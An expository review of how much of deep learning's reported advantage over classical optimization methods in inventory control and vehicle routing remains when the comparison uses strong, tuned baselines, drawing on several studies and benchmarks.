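# How much of deep learning's gain over classical optimization survives strong baselines

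## The problems, the classical methods and what makes a baseline strong

Operations research is the branch of applied mathematics that deals with decisions such as how much to stock, where to send each vehicle and in what order to process work. Some of its methods are more than sixty years old. Since about 2015, machine-learning researchers have trained neural networks to make the same decisions. *Survey on Neural Routing Solvers* (Ba, Lin and colleagues, 2026) counts 344 such methods in vehicle routing alone. Many of the papers report lower costs or faster answers than the classical methods, meaning those that use no neural network.

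A reported gain is always relative to a baseline, the existing method that researchers compare with the new one. Almost any method beats a poor baseline. The important measure is how much of the gain remains against a strong baseline, meaning the best existing method for the problem, properly tuned and given the same computing resources as the new one.

### Three problems

Inventory control is the problem of deciding how much stock to order. A grocer orders milk every evening and receives it some days later, a delay called the lead time. Unsold milk takes up space and may spoil, while an empty shelf means lost sales. The grocer has to order without knowing tomorrow's demand, and each order changes the starting stock for every later decision.

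Vehicle routing means deciding which vehicle visits each customer and in what order, as a parcel depot does when it plans deliveries for its fleet of vans. In the standard version, the capacitated vehicle routing problem, every route starts and ends at the depot, each customer gets exactly one visit, no van carries more than its capacity, and the aim is to minimize total distance. With a single van and no capacity limit, this becomes the travelling salesman problem.

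Scheduling means deciding when each job runs. Suppose a print shop has a leaflet that needs one hour on the press, and a book that needs two hours on the press and then six in the bindery. The press can handle only one job at a time. Both jobs are finished after nine hours if the leaflet goes first, but after eight if the book does. The job-shop problem is the same problem with many jobs and machines. Each job must go through its machines in a fixed order, which can differ from job to job, and the usual aim is to finish the last job as early as possible.

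An instance is one specific problem, such as a set of customers with their locations and demands. Large instances are hard because the number of possible solutions grows very quickly with size. A single van with 20 customers has more than a quintillion possible round trips. Practitioners therefore rely heavily on heuristics, which are procedures that find good solutions without guaranteeing that they are optimal.

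### Rules, searches and solvers

The simplest classical methods are fixed rules. For the grocer, a base-stock rule sets a target S. Each evening the grocer adds up the stock on the shelf and on order, subtracts anything owed to waiting customers, and orders enough to bring the total back to S. Boute, Gijsbrechts and colleagues (2022), in *Deep reinforcement learning for inventory control*, cite a 1958 proof by Karlin and Scarf that base-stock rules are optimal when customers wait for goods that are out of stock. Under certain conditions, a formula gives the target. If holding a unit for one period costs h and keeping a customer waiting costs b, the grocer chooses S so that demand over the lead time plus one period stays within S with probability b/(b + h). With h = 1 and b = 9, that probability is 90%.

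But customers who find no milk buy it elsewhere instead of waiting, and with lost sales the optimal policy has no simple form. A computer can still find it for small cases by working through every possible state, but a state now consists of the stock on hand and each outstanding order. If each of these numbers can take 20 values, a lead time of five periods gives 3.2 million states and a lead time of ten gives about ten trillion. Boute and colleagues call exact methods cumbersome for lead times above five and hopeless above ten. For lead times above ten, the grocer has to use a heuristic, such as a base-stock rule with a well-chosen target, which leaves room for a learned method to do better.

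Dispatching rules are the scheduling counterpart of base-stock rules. Whenever a machine becomes free, the rule picks the next job from the queue by a simple priority, such as shortest job first, earliest due date first or most work remaining first. In the print shop, "shortest first" starts with the leaflet and finishes after nine hours, while "most work remaining" starts with the book and finishes after eight. Such rules take almost no computing time and handle late changes easily. Their weakness is that they make each choice without calculating how it affects the rest of the schedule.

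Local search takes more time to find a better solution. It starts from a complete solution and tries small changes, such as moving one customer to another route or swapping two customers. It keeps every change that improves the solution and stops when no small change helps. The result may still be far from the best, because reaching a better solution can require making several changes at once, none of which helps on its own.

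Two routing methods often used as baselines address that difficulty in elaborate ways. One is Hybrid Genetic Search (HGS), which Vidal (2020) released as open-source code in *Hybrid Genetic Search for the CVRP*. HGS maintains a population of complete route plans. In each round it selects two as parents, favouring plans that have a short total distance and differ from the rest. It copies a random stretch of customers from one parent and adds the others in the order they appear in the second. A separate routine then splits this sequence into van loads so that the total distance is as short as possible, local search improves the result, and the new plan joins the population. From time to time HGS discards duplicates and the weakest plans. It also allows some overloaded vans, at a penalty, because very good solutions tend to lie close to the capacity limit.

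Keld Helsgaun's LKH-3 builds on a method for the travelling salesman problem. It removes several links from a tour at once and reconnects the pieces to make the tour shorter. To keep the search fast, it tries only a short list of promising links at each stop. LKH-3 also handles routing problems with limits on capacity and delivery time by penalizing solutions that break them.

Exact solvers can prove that a solution is optimal. Gurobi, a commercial product, works on problems written as linear equations and inequalities in which some quantities must be whole numbers. It first ignores the whole-number requirement, which yields an easier problem and a bound that no true solution can beat. Then it splits the problem into cases (van 3 visits customer 8, or it does not) and discards each case whose bound is worse than the best solution found. CP-SAT, a constraint solver in Google's free OR-Tools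 package, works from logical conditions such as "these two jobs cannot use the press at the same time". Each tentative decision rules out others. When the solver reaches a contradiction, it records the decisions responsible and never repeats that combination. Both solvers can also serve as heuristics, because they can stop early and return their best solution so far, with a bound on how far it is from the optimum.

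A well-known solver can still be a weak baseline. Accorsi, Lodi and Vigo (2021) report in *Guidelines for the Computational Testing of Machine Learning approaches* that, in papers that used a plain formulation, Gurobi and similar general solvers could solve routing problems with only about 20 customers. VRPSolver, an exact solver built for routing, consistently handles up to 200.

### How a neural network learns the same jobs

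Deep reinforcement learning (DRL) trains a neural network to make a sequence of decisions by trial and reward. In the grocer's case, a simulator generates demand day by day. The network receives the stock on hand and the outstanding orders as a list of numbers, and its output is a probability for each possible order quantity. The training program draws a quantity, records the resulting cost and moves on to the next day. After a batch of simulated days it adjusts the network's parameters θ by a small step:

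θ(new) = θ(old) − α × ∇L(θ(old))

Here L is a loss computed from the recorded costs, ∇L is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and α is the step size. Over many repetitions, orders that led to low costs become more probable. In other versions of DRL, the network estimates each action's future cost or combines such an estimate with the probabilities.

In routing, the action is choosing the next customer, and the reward is the negative of the total route length. In scheduling, the action is choosing the next job for a free machine, so the network replaces the dispatching rule. The network can instead be trained with supervision to imitate solutions from a strong classical solver. This makes training efficient, but the network is unlikely to outperform the solver, as Ba and colleagues point out, whereas DRL has no such limit.

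A graph neural network (GNN) is a type of network, and DRL is one way to train it. It suits problems that consist of things and links between them, such as customers joined by roads or jobs that share a machine. Each node starts with a list of numbers that describes it. In every round, the node collects messages computed from its neighbours' numbers and updates its own. *Exploratory Combinatorial Optimization with Reinforcement Learning* (2019) gives the two steps in general form:

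message to v = M(numbers of v, numbers of its neighbours, weights of the links)

new numbers of v = U(old numbers of v, message to v)

M and U are functions with learned parameters. After K rounds, a node's numbers include information from up to K links away, and a final function turns these numbers into a score for each possible action.

Researchers had two main reasons to expect such neural solvers to win. First, they could be faster, because most of the computation happens during training and the trained network can then solve large batches of instances in parallel on a graphics processor (GPU), whereas a classical search starts afresh on every instance. Second, they could take less expert work to design. Exact methods, approximation methods and heuristics all require specialist knowledge and much trial and error, as *Reinforcement Learning in Practice* (2022) observes, and a network might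 learn from data what experts now work out by hand. AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman strength at several board games without expert knowledge of them, made this hope plausible, and Boute and colleagues cite it as a breakthrough. A more modest aim is the hybrid method, in which a trained network makes some of the choices within a classical method.

The saving in labour is less certain than the saving in time, because some of the expert's work moves from designing the heuristic to tuning the network. DRL training can be unstable, and its results depend heavily on settings chosen before training, such as the number of layers and the step size. Boute and colleagues are optimistic about the technique but warn that the effort of finding a good design may keep it out of practical use.

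### Measuring a gain

The field usually measures quality by the gap, the distance of a solution's cost above the optimal cost. Where nobody knows the optimum, the best-known solution, meaning the best that anyone has recorded for that instance, takes its place:

gap = 100 × (cost of the solution − best-known cost) / best-known cost

The surviving gain is the cost that a new method saves relative to a strong baseline:

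surviving gain = 100 × (cost of strong baseline − cost of new method) / cost of strong baseline

The surviving gain is negative when the new method loses. An invented example shows how far it can differ from the gain over a weaker method. Suppose the minimum objective value for an instance is 100, and three methods reach the following values.

| Method (invented figures) | Cost | Gap | Learned method's gain over it |
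|---|---|---|---|
| Learned method | 101 | 1% | – |
| Tuned classical method | 102 | 2% | 1/102 = 1.0% |
| Simple rule | 115 | 15% | 14/115 = 12.2% |

A paper that compares the learned method only with the simple rule can truthfully report a gain of 12.2%. Against a strong classical baseline, the gain is 1.0%, because the baseline already saves 13 of the 14 units.

A baseline's gap to the optimum also limits how much any other method can improve on it. If a classical method is 2% above the optimum, even a perfect method saves slightly less than 2%. Queiroga, Martinelli and colleagues (2026), in *The XL Instances for the Capacitated Vehicle Routing Problem*, ran classical solvers for one minute per run on 10,000 instances with 100 customers and known optima. The mean gap was 0.003% for HGS, 0.479% for LKH-3 and 1.452% for the routing solver in OR-Tools, which is a local-search heuristic separate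 from CP-SAT. A perfect solver could therefore improve on OR-Tools by about 1.4% but on HGS by practically nothing, so speed is the only advantage a new method could still gain over HGS on instances like these.

### What a fair comparison must equalize

Five factors determine whether a comparison measures the new method or the weakness of the baseline: the choice of baseline, the tuning effort, the running time and hardware, the resources used for training, and the test instances.

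The choice of baseline solver can matter more than all other factors combined. Accorsi and colleagues found that most machine-learning papers wrongly counted OR-Tools among the best open-source routing solvers. When Vidal ran several solvers for equal time on the same processor, their average gaps across 100 standard benchmark instances were 4.01% for OR-Tools, 1.00% for LKH-3 and 0.11% for HGS. HGS did less well on instances with 1,000 to 10,000 customers, where Queiroga and colleagues measured a mean gap of 1.36%, compared with 0.07% for AILS-II, a local-search method designed for large instances. They ran HGS with its default settings, although its code carries a notice that it is meant for up to 1,000 customers, so better settings would probably narrow the difference.

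Tuning effort is easy to overlook because it happens before the experiment. DRL researchers typically train many versions of a network with different settings and keep the best, while classical routing methods usually run with one set of parameters for all kinds of instances. The experiment then compares a network fitted closely to one family of instances with a classical method that nobody tuned for that family. *How Good Is Neural Combinatorial Optimization?* (2022), a study of the travelling salesman problem, addressed this by including tuned variants of the classical solvers. It also added two strong solvers, EAX and MAOS, to the usual LKH.

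Running time means little without solution quality, since a search runs for as long as its user allows. A reported time of ten minutes for HGS doesn't show how good its routes were after ten seconds. Vidal recommends fixing either the time or the target quality for all methods, or, best of all, plotting quality against time throughout the run. Exact solvers need particular care because they often find an excellent solution early and spend most of their time proving that nothing better exists. Researchers should also run randomized methods several times and report the average.

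Differences in hardware also make running times harder to compare. In many studies the network runs on a GPU and the classical method on a CPU, often on a single core. *Sym-NCO* (2022), for example, timed neural methods on a GPU and other methods on a CPU. Accorsi and colleagues suggest that researchers also report times for a single CPU thread, or at least how much the GPU speeds up the network. Routing specialists still disagree about how to weigh GPU time against CPU time.

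Training cost is the price of the network's later speed. If training uses an amount of energy D, and each instance then costs e(neural) instead of e(classical), the network breaks even after

N = D / (e(classical) − e(neural))

instances. Afifi (2026), in *An Amortized Efficiency Threshold for Comparing Neural and Heuristic Solvers*, measured these quantities for routing with 50 customers. Training took 4.62 million joules. The network then used 6.6 joules per instance, against 40.7 for HGS with ten seconds per instance, so that training paid for itself after about 135,000 instances. But HGS also met the study's quality limit, a gap of 5%, when it stopped after only ten iterations, and in that form it used about 0.18 joules. Against this baseline the network never breaks even, because it uses more energy on every single instance. Short HGS runs used the least energy on a second computing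 platform as well. A user who needs routes much closer to the optimum would have to run HGS for longer, and the balance could shift back.

The last condition is that test instances should resemble the problems the methods will have to solve in practice. Many neural solvers are trained and tested on artificial customers scattered evenly over a square, whereas real customers cluster in towns. A difference between the instances a network trained on and those it must solve is called a distribution shift, and its effect can be large. The neural solver in *BQ-NCO* (2023) was trained on artificial instances with 100 points. Ba and colleagues measured its gap on the travelling salesman problem as 0.35% on evenly scattered instances of that size and 2.3% on those with 1,000 points. On standard benchmark instances with fewer than 1,000 points, many of them from real applications, the gap was 5.0%.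 Size alone can hardly explain that figure, since these instances were smaller than the artificial ones with 1,000 points. The neural and classical methods must also solve exactly the same problem. In routing with delivery windows, for example, specialists usually minimize the number of vehicles first and the distance second, so a method that minimizes only distance is solving a different problem.

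### Which baseline for which question

A claim about science, such as that deep learning has led to progress on routing problems, needs the best known method as its baseline. Beating a weaker baseline shows only that the new method is better than one the field had already surpassed.

A business decision starts from the incumbent, the method that the organization uses now, whatever its quality. For decisions about deployment, Afifi accepts as a baseline either the service that the network would replace or an alternative chosen independently of the test results. In the invented example, a firm that still uses the simple rule would cut its costs by 12.2% if it adopted the learned method, and that saving would appear in its accounts. Yet the tuned classical method would cut the same costs by 11.3%, perhaps with less effort to build and maintain. The firm can learn from a trial against the incumbent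 whether to change its method, but it needs a trial that includes the strong baseline to learn whether the new method has to be a neural network. Incumbents at real firms vary so much in quality that a gain over one is a poor guide to whether a neural network is needed.

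## Inventory simulations against tuned stocking rules

Weak baselines are easy to spot in small simulated inventory problems, because a computer can find the lowest cost that any policy could achieve. Researchers can then compare the neural network and the stocking rule with that minimum, and a poor rule's cost will be far above it.

### Three problems and their best rules

Most of this research concerns three problems. In the lost-sales problem, customers do not wait for an item that is out of stock, as when a grocer runs out of milk. The usual test instances come from Zipkin (2008), with random demand that averages five units per period. Each unsold unit costs 1 per period, and each lost sale costs between 4 and 39. Lead times are at most four periods, which is short enough to solve the problem exactly.

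In dual sourcing, a buyer decides each period how much to order from a cheap, slow supplier and how much from a fast, expensive one. A base-stock structure is optimal if the slow supplier takes exactly one period longer than the fast one, but no simple rule is optimal when the difference is greater.

Multi-echelon inventory is stock held at several levels, such as a central warehouse and the shops it supplies. A unit sent to one shop is no longer available to the others, so stocking decisions depend on each other. Theorists know the optimal policy only for special cases, such as a chain without branches, and computing it exactly soon becomes impossible as shops are added.

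For lost sales, one of the strongest simple rules combines two weaker ones. A base-stock rule comes close to the optimum when a lost sale is very expensive, because the grocer then keeps so much stock that the shelf is rarely empty. Ordering the same quantity every period comes close when the lead time is very long, because today's stock reveals little about the stock when the order arrives. A capped base-stock rule has both a target S and a maximum order r:

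order = min(S − units on hand and on order, r)

With a target S = 30, a cap r = 6 and 21 units on hand or on order, the grocer is nine units short of the target but orders only six. The rule has only these two numbers to tune. A very high cap turns it back into a plain base-stock rule, and a very high target makes the grocer order r every time. Myopic rules take more computation. They estimate the expected cost in the period when the order will arrive and choose the order that minimizes it. A two-period version also counts the cost in the following period.

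### A general-purpose algorithm

*Can Deep Reinforcement Learning Improve Inventory Management?* (Gijsbrechts, Boute and colleagues, 2018) tested A3C, then one of the most popular DRL algorithms, on all three problems. A3C trains a network with two outputs. The "actor" gives a probability for each possible order, and the "critic" estimates the total future cost from the current stock. Four copies of the network run in separate simulations. After a batch of periods, the program compares the cost that followed each order with the critic's estimate. Orders that led to lower costs than estimated become more probable, and the critic's estimate moves towards the observed cost. An extra term in the loss rewards randomness, so that the network keeps trying new quantities.

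The researchers tuned the network far more than the stocking rules. They fixed six of A3C's nine settings after a manual search, then drew 200 random combinations of the other three. Including the manual search, they tried about 250 combinations for each lost-sales and dual-sourcing instance. One combination took about 24 processor hours, and the whole search cost around $2,500 in cloud computing. The stocking rules had one to three parameters, which took seconds or minutes to optimize.

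A3C did worse than the best stocking rule in both the lost-sales and dual-sourcing problems. On six of Zipkin's lost-sales instances, its best policies cost 3.0% to 6.7% more than the optimum, compared with 0.2% to 1.5% for capped base-stock. A3C performed about as well as the one-period myopic rule, and it beat plain base-stock on five instances but did worse on the sixth. In dual sourcing, its costs were less than 2% above the optimum, but a capped rule designed for two suppliers stayed within about 0.1%. The paper's summary says A3C can match state-of-the-art heuristics, which is true of several good rules but not of the best one in either problem.

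The largest gain came on the multi-echelon problem, where the baseline was weakest. With one warehouse and ten shops, A3C's costs were about 9% lower than those of a base-stock rule with fixed targets in one setting and 12% lower in another. The researchers had no optimum to compare against and tested no stronger rule, so how much of the gain would survive a better baseline is unknown. Van Roy and colleagues had already reported savings of around 10% on this problem in 1997, using a much smaller network and 23 hand-designed inputs. A3C's clearest advantage was that it avoided the work of designing such inputs.

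A3C also beat capped base-stock on lost-sales instances with long lead times, up to ten periods. The cause was rounding. Demand averaged five units, so ordering five every period would let stock pile up, while ordering four would lose about a fifth of sales. A3C had learned to alternate between four and five. Gijsbrechts and colleagues then wrote a rule that orders four or five at random, tuned the probability, which was its only parameter, and found that the rule performed as well as A3C.

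### Algorithms built for inventory

Later researchers did much better by using the structure of the problem. Temizöz, Imdahl and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Controlled Learning for Inventory Control*, blame A3C's results on noise. A3C judges an order by the costs that happened to follow it, and those depend heavily on chance demand. In their example, a shop has one unit on the shelf and nothing on order, the lead time is two periods, and a lost sale costs 9. The shop can order one unit or none today, and orders one unit in every later period. The total costs over four periods are:

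| Demand over four periods | Order nothing today | Order one unit today |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 7 |
| One unit in periods 2 and 4 | 1 | 3 |
| One unit in every period | 18 | 9 |
| Average | 8 | 6.3 |

Ordering nothing does better in two of the three simulations but worse on average, so an algorithm that learns from one simulation at a time will often favor the wrong choice.

Deep Controlled Learning (DCL) therefore tests every order many times before the network learns from it. It starts from a base-stock rule and collects 5,000 stock situations by simulation. In each situation it tries all possible orders under the same random demand sequences, and lets the base-stock rule make the later decisions. Using the same sequences reduces the noise, because

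variance of (cost A − cost B) = variance of A + variance of B − 2 × covariance of A and B

High demand tends to raise the cost of both orders, so the covariance is positive and much of the noise cancels out. After each round of simulations, DCL drops the worse half of the orders and uses the remaining simulations on the better half. The network then learns from the winning orders to predict the best order for any stock situation. It replaces the base-stock rule, and the cycle repeats for three rounds of training in total.

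Alvo, Russo and Kanoria (2023), in *Neural Inventory Control in Networks via Hindsight Differentiable Policy Optimization*, took a different route, which avoids random trial orders altogether. Apart from demand, everything in a stock simulation is known arithmetic:

next stock = max(stock − demand, 0) + arriving order

cost = h × max(stock − demand, 0) + p × max(demand − stock, 0)

Here h is the holding cost and p is the cost of a lost sale. Given a fixed record of demand, a program can calculate how the total cost would have changed if an order had been slightly larger. An extra unit saves p if it prevents a lost sale, and costs h for each period it waits on the shelf. The program applies the chain rule backwards through all the periods and adjusts the network's parameters to lower the total cost. A simulator that allows this calculation is called differentiable, and the method is called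 hindsight differentiable policy optimization (HDPO). HDPO assumes that orders do not influence demand and that costs change smoothly with the order quantity, so it does not suit problems with a large fixed fee per delivery.

Six of Zipkin's instances appear in all three studies, so the results on them can be compared directly. The HDPO gaps come from Alvo and colleagues, and the others come from Temizöz and colleagues, who took the A3C figures from Gijsbrechts and colleagues.

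| Lead time | Cost of a lost sale | Base-stock | Capped base-stock | A3C, best of about 250 settings | DCL | HDPO, worst of 12 settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 5.5% | 0.2% | 3.2% | 0.00% | < 0.25% |
| 3 | 4 | 8.2% | 0.7% | 3.0% | 0.03% | < 0.25% |
| 4 | 4 | 9.9% | 1.5% | 6.7% | 0.04% | < 0.25% |
| 2 | 9 | 3.7% | 0.5% | 4.8% | 0.00% | < 0.25% |
| 3 | 9 | 5.1% | 1.4% | 3.1% | 0.01% | < 0.25% |
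| 4 | 9 | 6.4% | 1.0% | 3.4% | 0.04% | < 0.25% |

The third row shows how much the baseline matters. A3C costs 2.9% less than plain base-stock but 5.1% more than capped base-stock. DCL costs less than both, but its saving falls from 9.0% against plain base-stock to 1.4% against capped base-stock.

The specialized methods also trained much faster. HDPO came within 1% of the optimum in about one to eight minutes, and DCL took two to five minutes on a 128-thread processor. HDPO's true gaps may be even smaller than those in the table, since Zipkin rounded the optimal costs to two decimals and Alvo and colleagues could not detect differences below 0.25%.

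For lead times of six to ten periods, Temizöz and colleagues could compare only average costs. DCL cost more than capped base-stock on three of 24 instances when trained on 5,000 situations, but less on all 24 when trained on 20,000. The published costs imply that with the larger training set it saved 0.6% to 5.1%, mostly 1% to 2%. The biggest savings were at lead times of eight and ten with a lost-sale cost of 4, where the rule of ordering four or five units had matched A3C. Temizöz and colleagues did not test that rule, so part of the 5% may again come from rounding.

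DCL's performance depends more on how it allocates its simulations than on the network itself. Without the shared demand sequences and the step that drops the worse orders, its average lost-sales gap on small instances rose from 0.02% to 1.2%, slightly worse than the 0.8% of capped base-stock. On the larger instances, this reduced version cost 2.8% more than even plain base-stock.

### Where the best rule leaves room

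One explanation for these results is that networks gain only where theory offers no good rule. Temizöz and colleagues provide a test by applying DCL, with the same settings, to two further problems. In one, goods expire after a few periods, so the age of the stock matters as well as its quantity. The best rule they tested estimates how many units will spoil before the next delivery and allows for them. In the other, lead times are random and a later order can arrive before an earlier one. The best rule for this problem adjusts its target for goods in transit according to the current stock level.

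| Problem (small instances) | Average gap of the best rule | Average gap of DCL | Surviving gain, approximately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost sales | 0.8% | 0.02% | 0.8% |
| Perishable goods | 4.1% | 0.03% | 3.9% |
| Random lead times | 7.1% | 0.1% | 6.5% |

DCL is almost optimal in all three cases, so its gain over the rule depends almost entirely on how far the rule is from optimal. DCL also beat the best rule on instances too large to solve exactly, saving roughly 5% for perishable goods and 6% for random lead times.

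By contrast, Alvo and colleagues tested HDPO on a problem where it could not save anything, because a base-stock rule is already optimal for a single shop whose customers wait for out-of-stock goods. HDPO came within 0.03% of that rule's cost on average, which confirms that the training works. In a network where a warehouse passes goods on to between three and ten shops without storing them, HDPO's average cost was at most 0.15% above a theoretical lower bound.

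The explanation holds up, but a problem may lack a good rule either because it is hard or because few people have looked for one. Researchers have worked on lost sales since the 1950s, whereas there are few rules for random lead times with overtaking orders, and the one in the table dates from 2022. A better rule could reduce the 6.5%, just as ordering four or five units removed A3C's lead.

Learned policies should have more room to improve on classical rules in large networks of shops, since the theory covers few of them. Alvo and colleagues studied a warehouse that holds stock for up to 50 shops, and matched the structure of the neural network to the supply chain. Every shop uses a copy of the same small network, the warehouse has its own, and a third network summarizes the state of the whole system for both. In a simplified version of the problem, they proved that a policy of this form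 can come within a factor of 1 + C/√K of the optimal cost, where K is the number of shops and C is a constant.

The design greatly reduced the data needed for training. With 50 shops and only 16 demand histories, an ordinary network cost over 22% more than the best policy found, while the structured one stayed within 5% of that policy's cost. This is good evidence about how to build a network for a supply chain, but every policy in the experiment was a neural network, so the results don't show whether a network beats a well-tuned classical method there.

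### Grocery data and newsvendor rules

Real demand changes with seasons, holidays and fashions, but the classical formulas assume that it does not. A network that learns from thousands of sales records might have its best chance of beating them on real data. Alvo and colleagues tested this with 32,768 weekly sales series from Corporación Favorita, a large grocery chain in Ecuador. Each series covers one product in one shop over 170 weeks. The data did not include costs or lead times, so the researchers assigned both, with lead times of four to six weeks.

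The baselines were newsvendor rules. A forecasting network estimates the distribution of demand until the order after next could arrive, and the rule sets its base-stock target high enough to cover that demand with the usual probability, p/(p + h). Two improved versions tune this probability. One uses the single best value for all products, and the other uses a small network to choose a value from each product's costs. The rules used the exact lead times, while HDPO had to infer them from past orders and arrivals.

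When customers did not wait for out-of-stock products, HDPO earned up to 22% more profit than the best newsvendor rule. The advantage shrank as profit per unit rose, because the shops held more stock and lost fewer sales. When customers waited, the best tuned newsvendor rule did about as well as HDPO and sometimes better. Both experiments used the same products and irregular demand, so rich and changing data were not enough to produce a gain.

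Lost sales hurt the newsvendor rule because it subtracts all expected demand from the stock, including demand from customers who will leave empty-handed. It therefore underestimates how much stock will remain when the order arrives. Plain base-stock has the same flaw, and on Zipkin's instances a simple cap removed most of the resulting cost. Alvo and colleagues tested the capped rule on those instances but not in the grocery experiment, where a capped newsvendor rule would have been the natural strong baseline. Without it, the 22% is better read as an upper estimate of the surviving gain. It is also a gain in profit, so it is not directly comparable with the cost savings above.

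A simulation study from Amazon also suggests that the plain newsvendor rule is a weak baseline. *Deep Inventory Management* (2022) compares policies by their reward as a percentage of what an oracle that knows the future would earn. Its main method, DirectBackprop, is the same as HDPO.

| Policy | Starting with no stock | Starting from historical stock | Starting from stock built up by the newsvendor rule |
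|---|---|---|---|
| Newsvendor | 29% | 62% | 65% |
| Rule listed as "2.5*PHN" | 47% | 71% | 74% |
| A3C | 42% | 68% | 71% |
| ARS, a random-search method | 56% | 76% | 78% |
| DirectBackprop | 58% | 74% | 79% |

In the last column, DirectBackprop earns 21% more than the newsvendor rule but only 7% more than the stronger rule. Some of this specialized method's gain therefore survives, at least against the rules in this table. From every starting point, A3C does better than the newsvendor rule but worse than the stronger rule. It similarly fell between plain and capped base-stock on most of Zipkin's instances.

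### The same information for every method

Classical methods also include optimizers, which can plan afresh each period from the current stock and a forecast instead of following a stocking rule. The benchmark *gym-invmgmt* (Barati and Hu, 2026) compares optimizers, stocking rules and neural networks under identical costs, capacities and delivery times. Its 22 main scenarios cover two supply networks, steady and changing demand, and customers who wait or leave when stock runs out. In eight of them, shortages also reduce future demand. Most methods have an "informed" version, which receives details of the demand process, and a "blind" version, which has to estimate demand from past observations.

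The best method without access to future demand was an informed stochastic program. It draws a tree of possible future demands and finds the orders with the highest average profit across the tree. It then places only the first order and solves the problem again in the next period. The table covers only informed methods and gives each one's profit as a percentage of an oracle's.

| Informed method | Steady demand | Changing demand | All 22 scenarios |
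|---|---|---|---|
| Stochastic program | 97% | 99% | 95% |
| Multi-echelon base-stock rule | 88% | 67% | 72% |
| Best learned policy (a transformer network trained with DRL) | 74% | 77% | 75% |
| Hybrid: network that corrects a base-stock rule | 87% | 68% | 73% |

The base-stock rule outperforms the transformer when demand is steady, and the transformer outperforms the rule when demand changes, which fits the earlier explanation. But the optimizer beats both by a wide margin when demand changes, so a problem without a good rule can still have a strong classical method.

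Much of that margin arises because the informed stochastic program knows the average path of future demand, which few firms do. Without that information, the program reached only 66% of the oracle's profit, compared with 61% for an uninformed reorder rule and 60% for an uninformed network trained with SAC, another DRL algorithm. Comparing methods that have different information can even reverse the ranking. The informed transformer, at 75%, beats the uninformed stochastic program, although the program wins easily when both have information about demand.

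The networks were faster. The transformer took about 0.23 seconds for a simulation of 30 periods, while the informed stochastic program took 7.7 seconds. The difference hardly matters for one warehouse that orders once a day, but it could matter for a retailer with millions of products.

Barati and Hu's design also put the DRL networks at a disadvantage, because each had to handle every demand pattern on its supply network without retraining, and many were trained only once. Networks specialized for one scenario might score higher. The benchmark also omits HDPO and DCL, the two methods that came closest to the optimum on Zipkin's instances. Its results therefore show that a well-informed optimizer beats general-purpose DRL, but not how it compares with the algorithms built for inventory.

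## Routing comparisons with specialist solvers

Neural networks for inventory control gained most where the best stocking rule cost several percent more than the optimum. In routing, hybrid genetic search (HGS) leaves almost no such room for improvement on instances with 100 customers, a size that papers on neural solvers often use, so comparisons at that size depend heavily on how researchers measure running time.

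### How a network builds a route

Kool, van Hoof and Welling (2018), in *Attention, Learn to Solve Routing Problems!*, introduced the attention model, which many later neural solvers extend. It builds a route one stop at a time:

1. An encoder reads the whole instance once and turns each customer's coordinates into a list of 128 numbers. Three layers then update the lists. In each layer, every customer's list takes in a weighted average of the other lists, and the network learns which customers should get large weights. This is a form of the message passing in a GNN.
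2. A decoder summarizes the current situation by combining the average of all the lists with those of the first and the latest stop.
3. The decoder scores every customer against this summary. A mask rules out customers already on the route. In problems with limited capacity, it also rules out those whose demand no longer fits in the van.
4. A formula turns the scores into probabilities, the program picks the next stop, and the process returns to step 2.

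The last two steps use these formulas:

score of customer j = 10 × tanh(q · k(j) / √128)

probability of customer j = e^(score of j) / sum of e^(score) over all allowed customers

The model computes q from the summary and k(j) from customer j's list, and their product is large when the two match well. If three customers remain with scores of 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities are 67%, 24% and 9%. A greedy run always takes the most probable customer, while a sampling run draws one at random using these probabilities.

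Training uses sampling. For each random instance the program draws a route π of length L(π) and compares it with b, the length of the greedy route from the best earlier version of the network. It then adjusts the parameters against the direction

(L(π) − b) × ∇ log p(π)

where p(π) is the probability of the whole route. If the sampled route is shorter than b, the choices in it become more probable. If it is longer, they become less probable. For the travelling salesman problem, training took 128 million random instances. With 100 points each, that was about two days on two GPUs.

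Kool and colleagues wanted a single method that could learn to solve several routing problems with the same settings, including some problems for which no good heuristic exists. They did not aim to beat specialized solvers for the travelling salesman problem.

### Adding search

The attention model never revises a choice, so a poorly chosen early stop affects the rest of the route. Later solvers deal with this by generating many routes or repairing finished ones.

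*POMO* (Kwon, Choo and colleagues, 2020) uses the fact that a round trip has no natural starting point. Its solver builds one route from every possible first stop. It can also flip and rotate the map to get eight versions of the same instance. On the travelling salesman problem with 100 points, this gives 800 routes, and the solver keeps the shortest. The average gap was 0.14%.

Other solvers use their running time to improve solutions. LEHD repeatedly removes a section of the finished route and rebuilds it with the network. SGBS-EAS explores several partial routes in parallel and continues to train the network on the instance being solved. NeuOpt learns which links to replace in a complete route. NeuroLKH is a hybrid in which a GNN selects a short list of promising links for LKH to search.

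Search improves the network's routes but removes its speed advantage. In tests by Ba and colleagues on instances with 100 evenly scattered points, LEHD's gap to LKH-3's solutions fell from 0.58% to 0.002% when it rebuilt stretches of its routes. Its time for the whole test set rose from 27 seconds to 2.4 hours, compared with 11 minutes for LKH-3.

### The 12-hour claim

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) write in their survey, *Neural Combinatorial Optimization Algorithms for Solving Vehicle Routing Problems*, that LKH-3 needs 12 hours to find the optimal solution to one vehicle routing instance with 100 customers, while POMO needs one minute to find a solution less than 1% worse. They conclude that classical methods are a poor fit for urgent tasks such as ride-hailing.

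Their source for both figures is the POMO paper. But Kwon and colleagues state that they follow the convention of reporting the time for 10,000 instances:

12 hours / 10,000 = 43,200 seconds / 10,000 = 4.3 seconds per instance

POMO's one minute likewise works out to 6 milliseconds per instance. POMO is still 720 times faster, but a dispatcher with one set of routes to plan would wait about four seconds for LKH-3, not half a day. LKH-3 also doesn't prove that its solutions are optimal, so calling them "optimal" is wrong too.

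Even the ratio is a poor guide to how the two solvers compare on a single instance. POMO averages 6 milliseconds per instance because the GPU works on many at once, and it would probably take longer on one alone. LKH-3 can also solve several instances at once on separate processor cores, and 32 equally fast cores would cut its 12 hours to about 23 minutes. LKH-3 ran for 4.3 seconds on each instance, but it may have found a good route much sooner.

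Wu and colleagues themselves list unfair comparison with classical methods among the four main weaknesses of neural routing research.

### Missing rivals and untuned settings

*How Good Is Neural Combinatorial Optimization?* cites five neural papers that used OR-Tools as the classical baseline for vehicle routing. It reports no known neural paper in which the classical solvers were tuned.

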